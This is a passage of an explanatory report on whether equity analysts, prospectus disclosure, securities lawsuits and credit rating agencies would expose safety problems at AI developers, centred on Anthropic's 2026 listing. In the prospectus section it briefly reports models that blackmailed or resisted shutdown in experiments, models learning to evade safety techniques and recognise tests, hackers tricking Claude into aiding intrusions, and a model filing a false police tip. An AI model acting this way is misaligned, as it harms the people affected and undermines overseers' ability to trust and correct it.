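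Analysts rarely ask about the environment, so it isn't obvious how one analyst could have this effect. Jing and colleagues searched the question sessions of 1,995 quarterly results calls between managers and analysts, and found environmental questions in only 134, about 7%. Such questions became even rarer after analysts left. Companies that lost an analyst also spent less on the environment, filed fewer green patents and were less likely to link executives' pay to environmental goals, and some large investors sold their shares. An analyst who never asks about pollution may therefore still matter, partly by making a company easier for those investors to follow.

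Studies of workplace injuries have produced conflicting results. Bradley and colleagues examined eight brokerage closures and eight mergers, using injury records that American workplaces reported to the government from 2002 to 2011. Workplaces whose parent company lost an analyst had 2.7 more injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year than comparable workplaces, which averaged 8.3. The difference was 33%, and it ranged from 21% to 44% when the comparison group was chosen in other ways.

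Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share than at other companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the difference at 5% to 15%, based on more than 35,000 yearly workplace records at 868 companies. For a typical workplace, this meant a recorded injury or illness for one worker in 24 instead of one in 27. Injuries rose with output per worker and with cuts in discretionary spending, which suggests that people were working faster with less training and supervision.

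| | Bradley and colleagues | Caskey and Ozel |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the companies | Whether a brokerage closure or merger cost them an analyst | Whether profit just met the forecast |
| Injury rate | 33% higher after the loss | 5% to 15% higher when profit just met the forecast |
| Why this might happen | Fewer outsiders are watching | Managers push for output and cut spending |
| Main weakness | Only 16 events, and an implausibly large effect | No natural experiment |

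Both findings can be true, because having more analysts is different from being one cent short of their forecast. When Bradley and colleagues put both in the same calculation, companies with more analysts still had fewer injuries, and companies that just met the forecast still had more. But this calculation only compared companies and didn't use the closures and mergers, so it can't establish that analysts caused either difference.

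The 33% is hard to believe as the effect of one analyst. In the same data, injury rates were only 16% lower at companies at the 75th percentile for number of analysts than at companies at the 25th, so one departure would have to matter about twice as much as that whole gap. The abstract of the published version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* describes only an association between analysts and injuries. Bradley and colleagues mention that injury data became easy to get only recently, so most analysts in those years probably could not look up the rates they seem to have lowered. They may have learned of problems in other ways. Analysts based near a company had a larger effect than distant ones, perhaps because they visited more often.

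Caskey and Ozel's estimate is smaller and more believable, but a rush of orders could both lift profit to the forecast and tire the workers, without any pressure from analysts. Some details support their explanation. The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Managers seem to have protected safety better when someone else would penalise the company for injuries. A 2022 study of American companies, which UCLA Anderson Review also describes, found toxic releases 15% higher when companies were straining to meet forecasts. That study and Irani and Oesch's second experiment make pressure from forecasts the better supported of the two effects on safety. Monitoring by analysts probably reduces harm on average, but nobody has a reliable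 estimate of how much.

The pressure to meet forecasts probably carries over to AI developers more readily than analysts' monitoring does. Every listed developer will have forecasts to meet. But while factories have to count their injuries and toxic releases, no law makes a developer publish a yearly count of how often its models deceived users or broke into systems without permission, so analysts don't have that figure to react to.

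### One analyst more or less

Losing an analyst matters most at companies that few analysts cover. Irani and Oesch split their companies into two halves by number of analysts, and found that reporting got worse only in the half with fewer (12.4 on average, against 29.7 in the other half). Jing and colleagues found a clear effect on pollution in the third of companies with the fewest analysts (4.5 on average). The effect was about half as large and statistically weak in the third with the most (17.4 on average).

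At least 15 analysts already cover Anthropic, and more probably will by the new year. Losing one would probably change little, unless that analyst were the only one asking about the models' behaviour. Each analyst would matter much more at a smaller developer that goes public with three or four. Companies also polluted more after losing an analyst if their plants were far from the nearest EPA office, which suggests that analysts matter more when regulators are watching less closely.

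### What analysts have written about Anthropic

On 1 December, MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that, by the data company FactSet's count, at least a dozen analysts rated Anthropic a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling. Several analysts' notes had reached the press by then. Chittum (2026), in *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity' as stock slips*, spoke to or quoted analysts at three firms. Chinese financial sites summarised other notes in articles including 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026), 新浪财经's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026) and 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*. All six firms in the table recommend the shares.

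| Firm | First note | Target price | Reasons to buy | Risks mentioned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 19 November | $125 | Founders still in charge, safety built into development, models run on four kinds of chip, large market | Unexpected model behaviour, competition | 金融界 |
| Melius | 19 November | $155 | Heavier use per customer, more products per customer, cheaper tasks, research costs falling as a share of revenue | None reported | 钛媒体 |
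| Needham | 19 November | $150 | Demand for coding agents, record growth | None reported | Chittum |
| Wedbush | 23 November | $120 | Vast market, early stage of adoption | Longer training delays (in a later note) | Chittum; MarketWatch |
| Canaccord | 24 November | $135 | AI could take over work now paid for from wage budgets | Infrastructure commitments, rivals catching up | 新浪财经 |
| Baird | Week of 30 November | About 13% above the market price | Popularity with businesses, fast adoption of new models | None specified | MarketWatch |

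Citizens came closest to raising a safety concern. Its analyst, Patrick Walravens, listed the way Anthropic builds safety into its models as a strength and unexpected behaviour by those models as a main risk. Baird's analyst, Rob Oliver, called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears" and recommended it to investors who want growth. None of the published summaries discusses a particular safety incident, although rogue AI agents had been in the news since at least September. The full notes go to clients and are much longer, so some may say more. Even the sceptic Chittum quoted, the fund manager Ken Mahoney, was worried about money, mainly whether Anthropic could earn enough to justify its spending on infrastructure.

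Melius's list includes research costs falling as a share of revenue, which could put pressure on safety work. Melius isn't asking for less safety testing, and at Anthropic's rate of growth the share could fall even while research spending rose. But much of the company's safety work is probably in the research budget, and if revenue disappointed, cutting research would be one way to reach the lower share that Melius had promised investors.

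### The underwriters' analysts

The analysts with the closest ties to Anthropic work for its underwriters, the banks that sold its shares to the public, and as of early December they have probably not published research on it. FINRA, which regulates American brokerages, bars underwriters from publishing research on a company for ten days after its offering, and many banks wait 25 days. For Anthropic, the ten days ended around 29 November and the 25 days will end around 14 December.

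Citizens, Melius, Needham, Wedbush and Canaccord all published within ten days, so none of them can have been an underwriter unless it broke the rule. New Street Research issued a buy rating before trading began, according to Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic's Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO*. Baird started coverage just after the ten days, so its timing doesn't show whether it was an underwriter. The early reports don't identify any of the analysts as working for an underwriter.

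The delay exists partly because underwriters' analysts tend to be optimistic. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, 1999) studied companies that had listed in 1990 and 1991. Underwriters' analysts issued more buy recommendations on those companies than other analysts did, and the shares they recommended later did worse. The rules have since become stricter, so the bias may be smaller today.

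Anthropic's ratings were nearly unanimous before most of the underwriters' analysts could have issued theirs, so the underwriters' interest in the sale can't be the main explanation. Analysts who hurry to cover a new company probably like it more than those who wait, and any bank may hope for a role in the company's next share sale. The optimism may lessen somewhat as more analysts cover the company. Hong and Kacperczyk found that when a merger between brokerages left a company with one fewer analyst, the remaining analysts' forecasts became more optimistic, presumably because they faced less competition to be accurate.

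### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most computing-heavy stage of building it, until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Wedbush's analyst, Ygal Arounian, told clients that he expected no "material impacts" on revenue, though longer delays could change that. He wrote that the forecasts already allowed for short delays because Anthropic had a record of them.

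That is a sensible answer to the question his clients pay him to answer. Someone concerned with safety would ask what Anthropic hoped to fix in six weeks, how it would know whether it had succeeded, and whether it would wait longer if it had not. Arounian's note bears on the last question, because the company can learn from it roughly how long it could delay before it began to lose Wall Street's goodwill.

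Anthropic's shares closed above $100 for the first time that Monday and traded at about $110 the next day. The effect of the delay on the price can't be isolated, because Amodei had set out a plan for regulating AI in the same essay, and MarketWatch also mentioned a cybersecurity announcement that investors were expecting. At most, whatever investors disliked about the delay mattered less to them than the other news. Roberto Tallarita has warned that investors will press Anthropic if its safety choices hurt profits. That warning hasn't really been tested, because analysts expected this choice to cost almost nothing.

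A delay that put the forecasts out of reach would be a harder test. Citizens expects revenue to rise from $52.5 billion in 2026 to $137 billion in 2027, and Chittum reported a nearly identical forecast from Goldman Sachs. Forecasts that agree so closely give managers an unusually clear target. The injury research suggests that safety is most at risk when such a target is just within reach, since a company that will miss by a wide margin gains little by cutting corners. That research covers quarterly profit at established companies, so it is only a rough guide to a company whose revenue may more than double in a year.

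### SpaceX's AI business

The number of analysts who cover SpaceX is a poor measure of how closely anyone watches xAI. A brokerage may assign the company to someone with a background in aerospace or telecoms, and questions about xAI's models have to share limited time with questions about launches on the same conference call.

Analysts are more likely to react to a safety failure at Anthropic than to an equally serious one at xAI, Google or Meta, because AI is Anthropic's only business. If a problem at xAI were small beside SpaceX's other revenue, an analyst could reasonably leave it out of the forecast. Covering a rocket company could make an analyst more alert to safety, because a failed launch is public and costs money immediately. But that habit may not carry over to AI, since a model that hides its mistakes from users does no immediate visible damage.

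### How to tell whether an analyst is watching safety

The word "safety" in a note is weak evidence, particularly for Anthropic, which uses safety as a selling point. A useful note makes a claim that could turn out to be wrong. For example, Bradley and colleagues quote a 2017 Morgan Stanley note on the electronics manufacturer TE Connectivity, whose rate of recordable incidents had fallen from 0.47 per 100 employees in 2011 to 0.26 in 2015. An equivalent note on an AI developer would name a test, give the results for the last two models and explain any change in how the developer ran the test.

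A reader can next check whether the problem changed a forecast, a target price or a rating. Jing and colleagues mention an analyst at Zacks who downgraded American Electric Power from "outperform" to "neutral" in January 2020, mainly over environmental risks from burning coal. If a note lists unexpected model behaviour among the risks but its numbers would be the same without that risk, the analyst has acknowledged the problem without estimating what it might cost.

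Call transcripts often reveal more than notes because analysts can ask only a few questions and have to choose. Anthropic's first quarterly call as a listed company will probably take place early in 2027. A question such as "how do you think about safety?" invites a prepared answer. A better sign of attention is an analyst asking about a specific incident, requesting a number the company has not published, or returning to a point that managers avoided. A refusal to answer is also useful, since Jing and colleagues point out that investors may take it as a bad sign. A keyword search finds such passages quickly, but somebody has to read them, because "safety" on an AI company's call may refer to anything from a dangerous model to the safety of an investment. Jing and colleagues, who searched for environmental terms, checked by hand that each match concerned the environment.

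Readers can also look at how an analyst treats the cost of being careful. Some will count evaluators' access, extra testing and a late release purely as expenses. Others may weigh them against the lawsuits or lost customers that a failure could bring, and a few might ask whether the company is spending enough. The clearest comparison is between notes written just before and just after a publicised failure. If agents built on a company's model break into somebody's website and analysts change no forecast and ask no question in their next notes, they either overlooked the failure or decided that it would not cost shareholders anything.

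## What a stock market listing brings to light

Most of the numbers analysts use come from documents that listed companies must publish by law. These documents also describe the company's contracts, lawsuits and main risks, and investors who lose money can sue if the description misled them. When the documents mention a safety problem, it is usually because the problem could cost shareholders money.

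### What a listed company has to publish

A prospectus contains audited accounts, the managers' explanation of the results, and major contracts and lawsuits. It also lists risk factors, which SEC rules define as the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. After listing, the company updates most of this in an annual report (form 10-K) and in shorter reports during the year. It must also announce certain events, such as the departure of its chief executive or its auditor, within four business days.

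No item on the SEC's list requires a company to disclose how its products behave. The closest is a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack after judging it material. It covers only harm to the company's own systems and data. An AI developer would have to consider reporting a theft of its customer records, but the rule wouldn't apply if its model broke into a stranger's network. The developer would have to disclose that break-in only if it had become a material risk or lawsuit, or if omitting it made another statement misleading.

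### The test of materiality

The reasonable-investor test of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that such a person would consider the fact important. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. The Court told judges to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude, in light of everything the company does. As a rough formula:

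weight of an uncertain event = (probability × cost to the company) ÷ size of the company

Judges don't calculate this, and no particular result makes a fact material, but the formula shows how a serious harm can look too small to disclose. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a flaw in a model has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and that the developer would pay a tenth of it. The expected damage is $2 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is $200 million. That is 5% of the value of a developer worth $4 billion, and its managers would be reckless not to disclose the flaw. For Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price, the same loss is about 0.013% of its value.

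A problem can also become less material as the company grows. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC's figure of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A $500 million penalty would have equalled 11% of revenue in 2025 and 1.5% in those nine months. It would have been 0.14% of the roughly $350 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, took in during 2024. A safety failure in one unit of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX can therefore be quite large before the law clearly requires the company to mention it.

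In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies against treating everything below 5% as immaterial, because misstating even a small sum can hide a crime or turn a loss into a profit. A safety failure that costs Anthropic little money could likewise be material, since customers choose the company partly because they trust it. But managers first make that judgement in private, and outsiders generally hear about the problem only if the managers decide that it matters.

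Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, the website The State of AI wrote that a warning of human extinction would be "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". Such a risk is surely material under the Supreme Court's test, because shareholders would lose everything. But investors enforce disclosure rules by suing after the harm, and nobody could sue after an extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies the least reason to be careful about the worst outcomes.

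### Who checks a prospectus

Lawyers and accountants at the SEC read the draft and send the company written comments, asking it, for example, to explain a figure or make a vague warning more specific. They work from the document and the company's answers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC publishes its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes with a filing, so Anthropic's will appear in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Anyone can then check whether the staff asked about safety.

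Financial auditors read the whole prospectus, but outside the annual accounts they mainly check that nothing contradicts those accounts. Even some of the financial figures get a lighter check. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the third-quarter accounts Anthropic added on 2 November were unaudited.

Rijo counted 22 underwriters on the cover of that version. Underwriters can be liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they investigated reasonably, so their lawyers question managers and ask for a document to support each factual claim. If a developer wrote that it tests every model for dangerous behaviour before release, the lawyers would want to see test reports. A missing report could expose a developer that claimed to have run a test it had skipped. But the lawyers wouldn't detect a badly designed test, because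 they would rely on the developer's own report and not rerun the test.

None of these people tests a model. A company could pay a safety evaluator to test one and quote the results in its prospectus. But anyone the prospectus names as an expert has to consent and accept liability for that part, and few evaluators could afford the damages for an error in a trillion-dollar share sale.

### How lawsuits make concealment expensive

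Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering recover their losses from the company if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact that it had to include, even if the mistake was innocent. The claim can't exceed the offer price minus what the shares are worth. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $60 because of a misleading prospectus, buyers of its 980 million new shares could claim up to $22.5 billion. While the shares trade above $83, as they did in early December, buyers have essentially nothing to claim.

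The SEC's Rule 10b-5 also covers what a company tells investors later, in its reports and elsewhere. It is harder to use because investors have to prove that managers knew a statement was false or were reckless about it, and that the shares fell because the truth came out.

In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to pay $350 million to settle a lawsuit over its silence about a technical flaw, without admitting wrongdoing. Google had discovered in March 2018 that its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside app developers. It fixed the flaw and told nobody. In April and July, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story in October, the shares fell, and investors sued. In 2021 a federal appeals court let much of the case go ahead, reasoning that warning investors something might happen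 can mislead them if it has already happened. Google had found no sign that anyone misused the data, so the silence probably cost it more than the flaw would have. Even so, the settlement was about a tenth of a percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

Investors can also sue a company over what it says about physical safety. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, and they won a $265 million settlement. The money went to people who had owned shares, and the miners' families had to bring their own claims.

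A revelation that doesn't lower the share price gives investors nothing to sue over, even if it matters a great deal to other people. Twelve days after Anthropic priced its shares, Dario Amodei announced a delay in training its next model. If the shares had dropped, lawyers would have asked whether managers were already planning the delay when Anthropic sold the shares. There is no evidence that they were, and because the shares rose, no investor has a financial reason to find out.

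Liability also affects how companies write. Courts usually dismiss suits over vague promises, such as a commitment to safety, because no reasonable investor relies on them. A claim that a model passed a particular test is specific enough to be false, so a cautious lawyer may advise leaving it out. Lawyers have reason to include warnings, however, because a company that has warned of a danger has a better defence if it occurs. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

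### Injuries and emissions at listed companies

Disclosure to investors could still protect other people indirectly, by drawing attention to a company that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Research comparing listed companies with private ones gives conflicting answers on whether it does.

In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found fewer workplace injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and traced the difference to the media and regulators. The media paid more attention to safety at listed companies, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Inspectors were more likely to make non-routine visits to listed companies, and imposed heavier penalties for the violations they found there.

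In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster used American data on greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. They found that independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies with a financial sponsor, such as a private equity fund, did not differ from listed ones.

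The kind of harm could explain much of the conflict. An injured worker can complain to an inspector or a local reporter, and the employer faces fines and insurance costs. Greenhouse gases harm no identifiable neighbour, and emitting them was legal and free for most American companies in those years. More outside attention may help only when an outsider can make the harm expensive for the company.

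Part of the gap in penalties may also reflect closer scrutiny. Liang and colleagues found that safety inspectors watch listed companies closely. If environmental regulators do the same, listed companies would incur more penalties for the same conduct. Closer scrutiny can't explain the gap in emissions, but who owns the company might. A family that owns a factory may live near it and can accept lower profits, whereas a private equity fund has investors to satisfy.

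Neither result is as strong as the research on lost analysts, because companies choose whether to list. The newspaper closures come closest to a natural experiment, but they test the effect of the media, not of listing.

Both studies suggest that a listing would have only a modest effect on AI developers. Anthropic and xAI had outside financial backers before they listed, so they resembled the sponsored companies more than the independent ones, and Shive and Forster found no difference between sponsored and listed companies. The media already wrote about Anthropic constantly while it was private. Government inspectors don't make the kind of workplace visits to AI developers that Liang and colleagues studied.

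### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The risk section of Anthropic's October prospectus is 69,800 words long, about 30% of the document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared it with 50,400 words for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which filed in 2012. But length is a poor guide to danger. Quantinuum's section is also much longer than Meta's, even though quantum computers aren't expected to attack people, which suggests that much of the difference between Anthropic and Meta comes from changes in how lawyers write.

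Huxiu counted nine risk factors about safety, six of which concerned AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and AI that improves itself. In the most quoted passage, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives in full, Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI had expected the company to put such fears in more conventional language, but Anthropic was blunter.

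Investors had already seen this wording before the prospectus came out. Reece (2026), a software developer, quoted it from a Reuters story on 29 September. Reuters had reviewed an early version with 80 pages on risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages in the October version and noted that Amodei had previously put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

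The table sorts the main safety statements by whether they describe something that had happened and whether the public already knew.

| What Anthropic told investors | Had it happened? | Was it already public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could threaten humanity | No | Yes, in the press and in Amodei's own statements | ABC News; Reece; Nolan |
| People have got round its safeguards | Yes | Yes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had tricked its model Claude into helping them break into organisations | ABC News |
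| Its best models have abilities that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons | Yes, as an ability | Largely. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule this out | ABC News |
| Its models could blackmail people or resist shutdown | Only in experiments | Yes. Anthropic published experiments on blackmail in 2025 | Tsai |
| Its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, so it may become harder to measure whether they do what people intend | The first part, yes | Partly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models sometimes recognise tests | Nolan |
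| It might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research | Not yet | No, new on 2 November | Rijo |
| It had met that threshold | Yes, based on a forecast | No, new on 10 November | Anthropic |

The statements about past events are very general. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", but that sentence gives no date, model, victim or number of failures. Outsiders knew far more about some individual cases. Anthropic had published an account of three cyber tests in which its models hacked real organisations, and Philadelphia police had said that one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation.

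Nolan quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", a warning that deserves more attention than it got. Misbehaving models could therefore introduce flaws into their successors, or undermine the work meant to catch such flaws. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the company's own test results, including the underwriters' lawyers, and investors have little way to price the risk.

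### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments, imposes additional safety requirements if the company meets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 2 November, a week after the first public version of the prospectus, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, citing internal estimates and expectations for future models. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold.

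Anthropic based the second statement on a forecast. The policy counts a speed-up that is either observed or expected, and Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. The date therefore shows when Anthropic made this judgement. An outsider can confirm that the company made it, but not whether it was right or whether an equally strict company would have made it months earlier.

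The share sale may well have influenced the timing. Anthropic was about to raise billions of dollars from the public, and not disclosing a threshold it expected to cross within weeks would have been a legal risk. But METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on 5 November, between the two amendments, and Anthropic's policy might have required an announcement anyway. If liability did prompt the disclosure, this is the best example so far of a listing bringing a safety matter to light.

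In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the prospectus to mean that AI that improves itself is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to build it. Such AI is a safety concern, but investors could also take it as good news. A company has little reason to hide a warning that is also evidence that its plan is working. Whether Anthropic disclosed a threshold that forced it to withdraw a profitable model would be a better test of its candour.

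### What other developers disclosed

SpaceX's prospectus showed investors that xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, was also an important supplier to Anthropic, whose own prospectus was still confidential. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an article on a site for investors in private companies, mentions a reported contract under which Anthropic was to buy computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The contract was new information and plainly material, but it had nothing to do with how either company's models behave.

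Alphabet and Meta have warned about AI in their annual reports for years. In its report for 2018, Alphabet added a warning that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might hurt its brands and revenue. By its report for 2023, Meta was listing harmful content, misinformation, bias, copyright infringement and other risks of generative AI. These warnings describe possible harms that the press had already discussed at length. Like Anthropic's warnings, they treat harm to others as a cost to the company, but they are far milder.

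The Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong had more specific problems to disclose. The US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued MiniMax over copyright that September. Both events directly threatened revenue and were well known before the companies published their listing documents.

These differences are weak evidence about which developer is safest. Anthropic had just gone through a prospectus review, while Alphabet and Meta were updating old reports about much broader businesses, in which fewer AI problems would be material.

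### Whether Anthropic played down the danger

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treated the problem of models with the wrong aims as a mostly ordinary one. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. A day earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he had credited the company with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture.

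The best-known sentence supports his point about the grammar. "Concerns have been raised" leaves out who raised them, and a reader would not guess that the chief executive was among those who had put the risk at 10% or more. Lawyers may have preferred this wording, since an unverifiable estimate is awkward in a document that investors can sue over. But the vagueness doesn't come only from lawyers. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) complained that Amodei changed the subject when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans.

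Journalists who compared the prospectus with those of other companies came to the opposite conclusion. Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of share sales, and Reece, who thinks the risk to humanity is zero, was tired of the "extreme rhetoric". These judgements are compatible with Mowshowitz's, because Anthropic's warnings are extreme for a prospectus but milder than what some of its leaders and staff have said elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the criticism, but companies usually avoid discussing a prospectus in public during a share sale, so we can infer little from its silence.

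Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, the company delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. The delay is weak evidence for the first claim and against the second, because the company gave up little by delaying.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objected that the prospectus is meant to cover only the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he had compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and did not mention the loss of skills that can follow.

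Some of his examples weaken the case because they involve other organisations' systems, which Anthropic could hardly report on. One is an algorithm in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged people for fraud. But part of his idea already has a legal basis. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic has to report periodically to shareholders on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti notes that its disclosures so far describe effort more than results, and the law doesn't require an outside audit. A yearly count of serious incidents would fit into that report without any change to securities law.

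### How to read a risk section

Most of a risk section is standard language that lawyers copy from one prospectus to the next. A reader can use the following steps to find the parts that contain information about safety.

1. Collect every version. Under SEC procedures that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes, a company must publish its confidential drafts along with the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. For a company that is already listed, use the last few annual reports.

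2. Mark the verbs. "Have been circumvented" reports an event, while "may be circumvented" reports a possibility. For each event, look for a date, the model involved, the number of cases and the people affected. If all of these are missing, the company has admitted something without saying how bad it is.

3. Check the possibilities against the public record. Search news stories, the company's own safety reports and court cases for signs that the thing which "may" happen already has. This was the problem with Alphabet's reports in 2018. Work in the other direction too, by listing the incidents you know about, such as the false tip in Philadelphia, and searching the document for each one.

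4. Compare the versions with software that highlights changes. Most will be trivial. Between October and 10 November, for instance, Anthropic moved the creation of a class of employee shares from the completion of the offering to just before it. A change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" matters, and so does the disappearance of a warning or a promise, which is easy to miss when reading only the latest version.

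5. For each harm, ask who would pay for it. If the company mentions only lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, look elsewhere for an estimate of what the same event would do to everyone else.

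## What credit rating agencies and insurers check

Credit rating agencies often see more information about a company than its prospectus contains. A company that wants a good rating can show an agency its forecasts, contracts and spending plans in confidence, and the public sees only the rating and a few pages of explanation. Insurers can also demand private information, because they can refuse to cover anyone who withholds it. Either could learn of safety problems at an AI developer that shareholders never hear about. But they have a reason to ask only if they think those problems could leave lenders unpaid or lead to an insurance claim.

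### What a grade means

A credit rating reflects how likely the borrower is to default and, for many bonds, how much lenders would recover afterwards:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt that lenders do not recover

S&P and Fitch grade borrowers from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has already defaulted. Moody's uses slightly different letters. Grades of BBB− and above (Baa3 at Moody's) are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. In S&P's long-run records, roughly 1.5% of companies rated BBB defaulted within five years, compared with 6% or 7% of those rated BB. The line between investment grade and junk matters a great deal to borrowers because, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, or need more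 capital to hold anything riskier.

Lenders lose money only after shareholders have lost nearly everything, so a safety failure has to be very expensive to change a credit rating by itself. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion in September. If one of its models caused damage that cost the company $20 billion, shareholders would suffer, but Anthropic could still repay the $6.2 billion it owed. However, lenders receive the same interest whether Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion or $5 trillion, so they have more reason than shareholders to object to a plan with a small chance of ruining the company.

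### Who pays for the grade

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy to share ratings with people who hadn't paid for them, the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Becker and Milbourn report that in 2008 S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the value of most corporate bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays, but they consider a company's private information only if it does.

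AI has become good business for the agencies. In its *4Q25 Prepared Remarks*, Moody's told its investors that in one quarter it had rated more than $70 billion of borrowing, partly to fund AI, by companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. At S&P's highest fee rate in 2008, that much borrowing would have brought in about $30 million, although frequent borrowers get discounts. Consistently disappointing such clients would put a lot of an agency's future income at risk, but an agency would eventually lose investors' trust if it consistently flattered them.

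### What happened when the payer changed

S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the gap disappeared. A change in the economy or in a borrower's finances should have affected both agencies' grades, so it can't easily explain why S&P's moved towards Moody's.

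The higher grades reduced the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its grades only on the bonds where its conflict of interest was greatest. These bonds probably brought in higher fees or, according to the published version by Jiang and colleagues, had lower credit quality.

The higher ratings under issuer-pay may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines both agencies' switches to issuer-pay and reports that optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. Those agencies also became better at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid ones. The suggested reason is that companies share more private information with an agency they pay. Payment can therefore both improve an agency's access to information and make its ratings more generous.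 The default records are the better test of quality, and they are evidence against the view that issuer-pay simply corrupted ratings.

### When a new rater helps and when it hurts

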